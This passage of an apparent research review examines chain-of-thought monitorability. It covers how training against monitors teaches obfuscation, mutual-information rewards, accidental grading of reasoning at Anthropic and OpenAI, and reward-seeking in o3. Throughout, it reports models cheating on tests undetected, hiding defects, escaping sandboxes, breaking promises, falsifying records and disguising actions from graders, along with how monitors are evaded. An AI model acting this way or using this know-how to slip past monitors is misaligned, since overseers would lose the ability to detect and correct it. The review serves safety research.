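In the other task, the model had to plant a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness, in a piece of code while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In both tasks, as the sorting predicted, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, because the models had a strong tendency to reason openly. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even when the reward seemed to encourage it. However, the same people defined the categories and chose the two tasks, so this was a fairly easy test of the categories.

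Applying the categories to real training is harder, because the definition depends on what work the policy must do to earn the output reward. For example, OpenAI trained a coding policy against a monitor. When that policy can solve a problem, honest code passes the tests and the monitor doesn't penalise reasoning that describes it, so the two rewards are compatible. They conflict when the policy can pass only by cheating. The same pair of rewards can therefore change category with the difficulty of the problem or the skill of the policy, and may change during a run as the policy discovers new ways to cheat.

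The strictness of a length penalty also matters, because the penalty becomes a problem only when it is too strict to allow the shortest honest account of the reasoning. If every flip in the coin task turned the coin over, for example, the policy could write "six flips, an even number, so still heads", which is short and clear. Nobody knows how long the shortest honest account is for a real programming task.

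Graders of reasoning quality are also hard to fit into these categories. A perfect grader of sound steps would be aligned with an outcome reward on most problems. But it would give rollout B in the mask problem a low score, even if the unsound working was an honest record of the policy's reasoning. We can't tell from the categories whether training would then teach the policy to solve the problem properly or only to write steps that look sound.

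The framework can't classify the rewards in the previous subsection, because none of them applied to the reasoning. It assumes that the important computation passes through the written reasoning, but the policy that answered with negative numbers could use this trick without writing it down.

### Paying for reasoning that predicts the output

A policy can avoid a penalty for bad reasoning by leaving that reasoning out. Some researchers have instead rewarded reasoning for being informative. The most direct method rewards the policy whenever a monitor correctly judges its behaviour from its reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes their gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggests that a yes-or-no signal may give the policy too little guidance on what to change. The method also requires someone to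 decide in advance which misbehaviour to look for and to label examples of it.

In their information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues use a reward that needs no labels. It is based on mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For rollout $i$ in a group of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i \mid x, z_k)$$

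The first term measures how likely the policy is to write this output after the reasoning from the same rollout. The second measures how likely it is to write this output after the reasoning from an average rollout in the group.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that one of four coding rollouts states a plan in its reasoning to hard-code the test answers. Its program has a probability of 0.8 after that reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning of each of the other three rollouts. The average is 0.275, so the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, about 1.07. If the reasoning were so generic that the program was equally likely after all four, the estimate would be 0. In training, the estimate is divided by the length of the output, rescaled and capped before it is combined with the other rewards.

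The theory behind this gives a limit on what any monitor can do. Let $Y$ be the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating. Reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor, compared with reading only the prompt, by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where the term under the root is the mutual information between that property and the reasoning. Without such information no monitor can gain anything. But the training reward measures information about the whole output, and some of that may have nothing to do with cheating. It may also be in a form that a monitor can't read.

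The experiments used three tasks in which cheating was possible: BigMath, a programming task with two visible tests and one hidden test, and translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where an empty statement also passes the syntax check. When the reward included a monitor's verdict, the programming policy cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating. This reproduces OpenAI's result in an open model with 7 billion parameters.

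With the information reward added, the programming policy learned to stop cheating, the BigMath policy never started, and the Lean policy still cheated, but much less. On programming and BigMath, the monitor ended up about as accurate as in runs that directly rewarded correct verdicts using true labels.

A language model also scored the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, which is how completely the reasoning contains what is needed to reach the answer.

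| Reward | Programming | BigMath | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The policy trained with the monitor had learned to mislead it, yet its reasoning scored 3.27 in the BigMath column, almost as high as the 3.33 for the policy that never started cheating. Fake working can be thorough, so coverage scores are weak evidence of honesty unless a second measurement shows what the policy did.

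The information reward can also be exploited, because a policy could copy its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues did not see this in their main runs, so they tested for it with a more capable model, GPT-OSS-120B, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. When the prompt described the estimate in detail and how to exploit it, a judge found deliberate attempts in only 1.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.1% under a standard prompt. But a vaguer prompt, which mentioned only that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, raised the share of chains with at least two copies of the answer from 3.8% to 55.1%.

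The researchers don't consider the resulting differences in estimated information meaningful, although the estimate was 26% higher under the vaguer prompt than under the standard one. Copying earns little reward when the rollouts agree, because the answer is then just as predictable from any other rollout's reasoning. For the same reason, the reward can do little to improve the reasoning in a group whose outputs are all the same.

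### Repairing reasoning after the damage

*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies the same idea in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no task reward and no monitor. It also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of rollouts in each group, so training concentrates on the rest. And it limits how far the output that follows a given chain of thought can drift from what the original policy would have written. This limit discourages a private code, because giving an innocent phrase a new meaning would change the output that follows it.

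Two of the tests started from policies that had learned to conceal misbehaviour. One was a programming policy trained against a monitor. The other was a customer-service model fine-tuned on documents that taught it to hide product defects and described a monitor that would get it shut down.

| Policy | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Rollouts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
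| Programming | Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Programming | Monitor's recall on cheating | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer service | Denies a defect it knows about | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service | Monitor's recall on those denials | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The programming policy cheated undetected in about 85% of rollouts before the repair and 17% after it, calculated by multiplying the cheating rate by the share of cheating that the monitor missed. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a policy that was rewarded simply for length and wrote about as much.

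Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more open reasoning. The programming policy mostly switched to reasoning that led to honest code, which it could already write. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement and distinguish it from revelation, in which the policy behaves as before but its reasoning now discloses the behaviour. Replacement is welcome, but a monitor matters most when the policy still misbehaves, and in the programming task it still missed nearly two-thirds of those cases.

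The third repair was on GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to shorten its reasoning. Its average on GPQA had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 0-to-4 scale that combines coverage with readability. The repair restored 56% of the loss, about 0.18 points, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. A reward for length did about as well here, so the information itself may not have added much.

The method also helped a policy that nobody had damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would respond safely rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter. (Balanced accuracy averages the results for safe and unsafe responses, so guessing gives 50%.)

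The evidence that the reasoning had more influence on the answer is weaker. On GPQA, the share of chains with at least one passage that measurably shifted the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a policy that tries to evade a monitor. Both papers come from largely the same researchers. Still, their reward differs usefully from most reasoning rewards because it favours reasoning that predicts what the policy will do, whether right or wrong. RLCER, by contrast, selects criteria that predict a correct answer.

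### Whether to train on the reasoning at all

Opinion among safety researchers has shifted on whether to reward the process or the outcome. One commenter on the forum post for the paper by Korbak and colleagues recalled that the consensus a couple of years earlier had favoured rewarding the process. Another replied that even then many people at OpenAI had wanted outcome rewards for safety reasons, to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought. Uesato and colleagues argued for the older view, that judging the process is safer. Baker and colleagues think their results complicate that argument, because using a monitor in the reward is a form of process supervision.

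The blogger thezvi takes the strictest version of the newer view in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on the final output and never on anything they use to inspect how the model got there. The post quotes an earlier argument by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Each use of the detector as a reward therefore makes it less useful for finding bad thoughts.

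The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a softer recommendation that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". Baker and colleagues accept that this restraint may make models slightly weaker or more expensive, and call this a monitorability tax.

The best objection to leaving the reasoning out of the reward is that output penalties and outcome rewards change it anyway. Fixing only the loopholes that a monitor finds may also leave the policy with those the monitor can't see. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see the reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, agrees that it is probably better not to optimise against the reasoning,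 but warns against treating this as a cure-all, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of what it writes.

The policy of restraint has not kept monitorability stable either. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. Many things changed between those models, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the decline.

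Defenders of restraint can answer that the pressure varies in strength. Baker and colleagues think the subtle kinds probably do less harm than training against a monitor, but they want this measured. Reward targeting can also remove part of the pressure from output penalties. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, adds that reasoning nobody has trained to look good lets researchers compare what a developer tried to teach a model with how it came to think. This benefit has little to do with catching individual cheats.

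A very different position starts from the character companies give their models, such as a helpful and honest assistant. In some models the answers come from this assistant, but the reasoning reads as if a detached planner were working out what the assistant ought to say. If the planner's reasoning leads to a good answer, training strengthens the skill of predicting approved behaviour, which would be just as useful to a model with other aims. If the assistant did its own reasoning, training might strengthen its good motives instead. For that, a developer would probably have to train the reasoning and the output together so that both come from the same character.

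People at OpenAI have replied that their models have a fairly stable character even though the models' reasoning sounds detached. Those who favor a single character across reasoning and answers respond that Anthropic's Claude models, whose reasoning sounds more like the assistant, seem even more stable, and that future models will need much more stable characters than today's. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the companies' training differs in too many other ways.

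A reward for reasoning in character is compatible with honesty while the policy behaves well, because an honest account of good behaviour is already in character. But when the policy is about to cheat, an honest account would be out of character, so the reward favours leaving it out. The reward would therefore make the reasoning less honest in the cases that monitoring is meant to catch. This matters less if the training works so well that the policy has no tendency to cheat, but the developer would need a way to confirm that without relying on the reasoning.

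A possible compromise is to train the character on outputs alone and hope that it carries over to the reasoning. But this relies on the same spillover that made small models stop mentioning their hints, and the character learned this way might be only a writing style.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers could train one policy to show the character only in its outputs and another to show it in its reasoning as well. They could then give both a task where cheating earns more reward and use an independent check to record when each one cheats. If the second policy cheated less and its monitor caught the same share of the remaining cheating, the case for a single character would be much stronger. If the monitor caught a smaller share, the result would resemble OpenAI's experiment with the monitor.

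## Reports from AI companies that graded reasoning by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that it had accidentally shown graders the chain of thought of some commercial models during training. These accidents are natural experiments involving far larger models than the deliberate experiments did, and production graders that nobody had designed to punish honest reasoning. But a company rarely trains the same large model twice, so it is hard to know how the model would have reasoned without the error.

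### Three lapses at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of rollouts. These rollouts all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and maths problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

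Reward code can receive the reasoning without using it. For example, code that only runs tests on a program gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on how often the reasoning changed the score. But in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are trained to predict which response people would prefer and could easily give tidy or agreeable reasoning higher scores.

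Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. In one test, the model performed just as well on maths problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. This test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

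Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret one, and measures how often it completes the secret one without a monitor noticing. In rollouts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because it also affected the immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, and because Mythos Preview is much more capable.

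Because the error affected only three kinds of task, the other tasks could serve as a comparison group. A commenter on Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between the affected tasks and programming. A difference that appeared only after the error would be good evidence that the error had an effect. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had none, because habits learned on one kind of task can spread to others.

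Redwood describes two other lapses. In one, an error let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of the training samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders could see the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority.

The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood estimates that noticing it in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to protect Mythos Preview would have taken a couple of person-weeks. If 8% of rollouts are exposed, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including none of them. An error affecting 0.01% of rollouts is much harder to catch, because a 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000 samples. For such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought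 and tests whether the score changes.

### OpenAI's search through past training

OpenAI found that graders had been able to see the chain of thought during the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's post about Anthropic had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI discovered the problem by building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it on earlier training runs. It published the findings in May 2026, after sharing a draft with Redwood. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

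OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did not substantially affect monitorability. Redwood reviewed the evidence for this conclusion, including a comparison of graders, a monitorability score and training experiments.

OpenAI checked how often a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning but had slightly different prompts, so seeing the reasoning made no more measurable difference than rewording the prompt.

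The monitorability score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It multiplies the share of positive cases that a monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of innocent rollouts scores 0.855. Flagging everything scores 0, and guessing by coin toss averages 0.25. Guan, Wang and colleagues released the code for this measure and most of the datasets with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other developers can test their own models.

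The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. The rerun is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any of these incidents, but OpenAI didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version built to reason at length.

In the training experiments, OpenAI rewarded particular properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, to see how much training it took to change them. Various amounts of reinforcement learning were not enough to change them. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model, so a large change in these properties is unlikely in the released models too.

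### An effect too rare to measure

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its remaining concern is that all of these measurements could miss rare and specific effects.

Suppose that in 0.1% of the rollouts the affected grader scores, the policy writes that it has misaligned goals and wants power. The grader scores these rollouts lower and all others normally. The policy learns to stop mentioning the goals, and its reasoning otherwise stays the same.

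The comparison of graders would probably miss this. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different prompts could plausibly disagree 3% of the time even if neither saw the reasoning. Penalizing the rare mentions would raise the disagreement to only about 3.1%. OpenAI would need more than 450,000 independent rollouts for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

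The monitorability score would barely change either. If the monitor had relied on such a mention to catch one in every 1,000 misbehaving rollouts, losing it would lower the true positive rate from 90% to 89.9% and the score from 0.855 to 0.854. The score might not change at all, because a policy could stop mentioning its goals unprompted and still write down its plan before every harmful action.

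Redwood finds the training experiments compelling for the properties they covered, but notes that training may change different properties at different speeds. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments for rare statements about misaligned tendencies.

Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such statements. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered its scenario unlikely but couldn't share why. They may have read enough rollouts, or had models search enough of them, to rule out that the policy mentioned such goals 0.1% of the time. But they could still have missed a milder version, in which the policy stopped mentioning something close to a misaligned goal.

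The main harm in this scenario is that the company loses an early warning that it has trained a model with bad goals, though a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging action. The model might also misbehave subtly in ways it doesn't write down, and pass its problems on to later models that learn from its outputs.

The check that Redwood proposed for Anthropic could test part of the scenario without retraining. OpenAI could insert a statement about misaligned goals into the reasoning of existing rollouts and have the old grader score the original and edited versions. This would show whether the grader gave lower scores for such statements, but not whether the policy had ever produced them.

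### Why the scale of training matters

Redwood's review gives the share of all rollouts affected in this scenario as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of that. The published figure fits another case in the review, where seeing the reasoning changes the grader's score in 1% of the rollouts it grades.

Even the larger share is tiny, but in an enormous training run it can still be a lot of training. OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used, because the figure is commercially sensitive. Redwood suggests that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per rollout.

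| Hypothetical effect of seeing the reasoning | Share of all rollouts | Tokens affected | Rollouts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for rare mentions of misaligned goals | 0.0015% | 150 million | 15,000 |
| A changed score in 1% of graded rollouts | 0.015% | 1.5 billion | 150,000 |

These would fill about 29 and 293 training steps at the 512 rollouts per step that DeepSeek used for R1. Redwood argues that the affected training could plausibly exceed the total training in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability, and that OpenAI's base model is also smarter. The correction doesn't change this argument for the 1% case, but it weakens it for the rare mentions, because the whole run would have to be ten times larger for the comparison to hold.

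To compare weak pressure over a long run with strong pressure over a short one, Redwood also assumes that the effect on the reasoning is proportional to the strength of the pressure times the number of rollouts. If the reasoning causes one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, a billion rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 rollouts in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. Redwood expects this to hold for simple policy-gradient methods with small learning rates and knows of no strong evidence against it.

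But the rule could underestimate the pressure if the trainer rescales rewards within each group, as GRPO does. When the responses in a group would otherwise get equal rewards, rescaling makes a tiny penalty for an honest remark count as much as a large one. How much this matters depends on how OpenAI normalizes rewards and how often such ties occur.

Being rare doesn't necessarily protect a remark either. In the simple model of how traits spread, a given difference in advantage reduces the odds of a rare trait by the same percentage per update as the odds of a common one. A remark that appears in one rollout in 1,000 could therefore disappear as quickly as one that appears in one rollout in ten, and far fewer people would notice.

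More disclosure would settle some of this, and Redwood suggests that OpenAI publish the average difference in reward between graders that saw the reasoning and graders that didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood says the post still would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively. Redwood's 80% judgement does not assume selective reporting.

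### Other causes of less readable reasoning

The timing at OpenAI suggests that the accidents don't explain why reasoning has become less informative, which makes them less worrying. The sharpest decline, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra was released in September 2026, months after OpenAI had begun scanning its training for this error. OpenAI researchers attribute the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning.

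Astra also has much better control over what it writes. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by telling a model how to reason, for example without mentioning a particular topic, and checking whether it complies. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI reported that reasoning models were bad at this, and that further reinforcement learning made them worse. They proposed controllability as an early warning, since a model that can't change its reasoning on request is unlikely to be good at hiding a plan in it. They cautioned that even when controllability is low, direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it less monitorable.

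That reassurance didn't last long. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol controlled 16.1%, and Astra controlled 60.9%. Astra has now caught up with Claude models, which used to have far more control than OpenAI's, so a model can evidently reach this level without a known accident comparable to Anthropic's. The earlier gap therefore doesn't show that those accidents gave Claude models their control.

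OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how training as a whole affects controllability and how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models are better at unwritten reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately before any reinforcement learning. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

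The reinforcement learning finding conflicts with the March result. The effect may depend on the model or the training tasks, but developers can no longer expect more reinforcement learning to keep controllability low. The perplexity finding may be harder to act on, because the purpose of pretraining is to predict text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish theirs.

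The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar trends in its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. AISI had cautioned in September that its estimate for Astra might be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

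AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result measures their ability to do this, not how often they do it unprompted.

Another AISI test measured whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the rollouts, so about 16% of all rollouts ended in an undetected escape. Grading the reasoning can hardly explain this result, because the monitor didn't read the reasoning.

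In Redwood's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training in effect discourages it. He thinks other causes matter more than the accidents. Claude models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output, so training on the output affects the reasoning too. The example transcripts that a model learns from early in training may also include cases where an earlier model clearly reasoned about something without writing it down.

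Accidentally grading a model's reasoning could affect later models even after the company fixes the error, because companies sometimes train new models on transcripts from earlier ones. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. A commenter on Redwood's review adds that a new model might learn even from a monitorable model's transcripts that its reasoning should look nice.

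The accidents probably had little direct effect, but the inherited effect is much harder to rule out. Redwood concludes that campaigners and company staff shouldn't focus too heavily on keeping graders away from the reasoning, because that alone may not preserve monitorability.

Whatever the cause, less informative reasoning makes a company's other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's production monitors read both the reasoning and the actions. If the simulation's monitors did too, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if they hypothetically caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved only a quarter less often.

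### What the companies allow now

Anthropic reports that it doesn't train against any monitoring of the chain of thought or of a model's internal activations, with two exceptions. One is the technical error. The other is a set of filters that helped select transcripts from earlier models for a new model to learn from, and that had access to the reasoning in those transcripts. This selection involves no reward, but a model that imitates the selected transcripts can still learn to produce reasoning that passes the filters.

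Anthropic acts on what its monitors find. When Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts and gave itself extra access during early internal use, staff added training tasks that penalized such behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the work, so the model would gain nothing by doing the same things covertly.

One of Anthropic's tests shows why it keeps monitors out of the reward. Staff asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of known reward hacks so that a training monitor would be less likely to notice them. When the model had one attempt at each transcript, the monitor detected every hack often enough to treat it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Training against a monitor would give a policy many more chances to learn from the monitor's verdicts.

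OpenAI's policy on direct pressure is similar. In a March announcement, Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated the company's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. They also promised that OpenAI would report controllability for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI later found graded reasoning in that model and others, so keeping its commitment on direct pressure depended on checks it didn't yet have.

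An accident of this kind threatens more of OpenAI's safety case than Anthropic's. Anthropic already has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought reflects its reasoning completely and accurately, and Redwood notes that the company's risk report relies little on monitoring it. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, though it is also adding other safeguards. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which look for signs of misbehaviour inside the network, as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

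OpenAI is also investigating training methods that would encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation. The information reward developed by Anwar and colleagues is one possible approach, but using it would deliberately put training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI would then have to narrow its commitment so that it ruled out only some rewards for reasoning.

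## Observations of finished models that work towards the grader

Some models reason about what will score their work, though shortcuts can also spread without any awareness of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved late in training. When a user asked for an odd number but stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

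A reward-seeking model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If outcome rewards alone produce this tendency, rewarding the reasoning as well would give such a model an incentive to tailor its reasoning to the grader too.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed.

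The researchers chose coding style questions with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles and internal memos, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader favours comprehensions. It wrote another 4,600 in which users prefer loops. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never showed AI models following either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

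Both copies then wrote code for tasks whose prompts mentioned neither preference. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users like } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where $f$ is the style and the rate is the share of programs that use it. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. For comparisons across tests, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

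The opposing preference is needed because models otherwise guess that different parties agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but models sometimes recognised the conflict as a test. With that method, o3's early checkpoint often looked more reward-seeking than its late one, which is the opposite of the result from the documents.

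Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

### The gap grew during o3's training

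The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, trended upwards whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so o3 had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model needed a restricted tool to complete some code, and could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

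| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% is its ordinary behaviour. The 9% is surprising. The model mostly kept its promise after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Some of the drop probably came from reading so much about honesty, which would affect both conditions. A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

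These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, so better recall might explain some of the rise. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient.

Two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison. The training rewarded passing unit tests, with no supervision of the process, and both models learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to do so seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

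In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with outcome rewards, and found no effect. A null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked. They warn that finding no gap in a new model could mean the set-up was poor.

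### What safety training did

All four o3 checkpoints came from before safety training, so the study doesn't show whether that training reduced reward-seeking. The closest evidence is OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). It reports how often o3's written reasoning discussed grading or oversight from outside the scenario, which it calls metagaming, both at the end of capability training and in the released model.

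| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| A quiz where a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Records that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

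The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account. OpenAI's researchers were still working on a way to tell these apart. A commentary in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, by someone who studied o3's reasoning, argues that safety training clearly did not remove the habit completely, and that the biggest question is how much of it was only masked. It also rejects the reassuring view that o3 merely wanted a high score on the task at hand. A model can pursue the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and o3's reasoning didn't show which it was doing.

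The habit also made the reasoning harder to read. During capability training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review, and a monitor searching for words like "grader" would have missed these passages.

### Thoughts about the grader that never reach the page

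Researchers can also look for reward-seeking in a network's internal activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a small number of training episodes in which the model reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. In one episode, it considered how to disguise certain actions so the grader wouldn't notice them.

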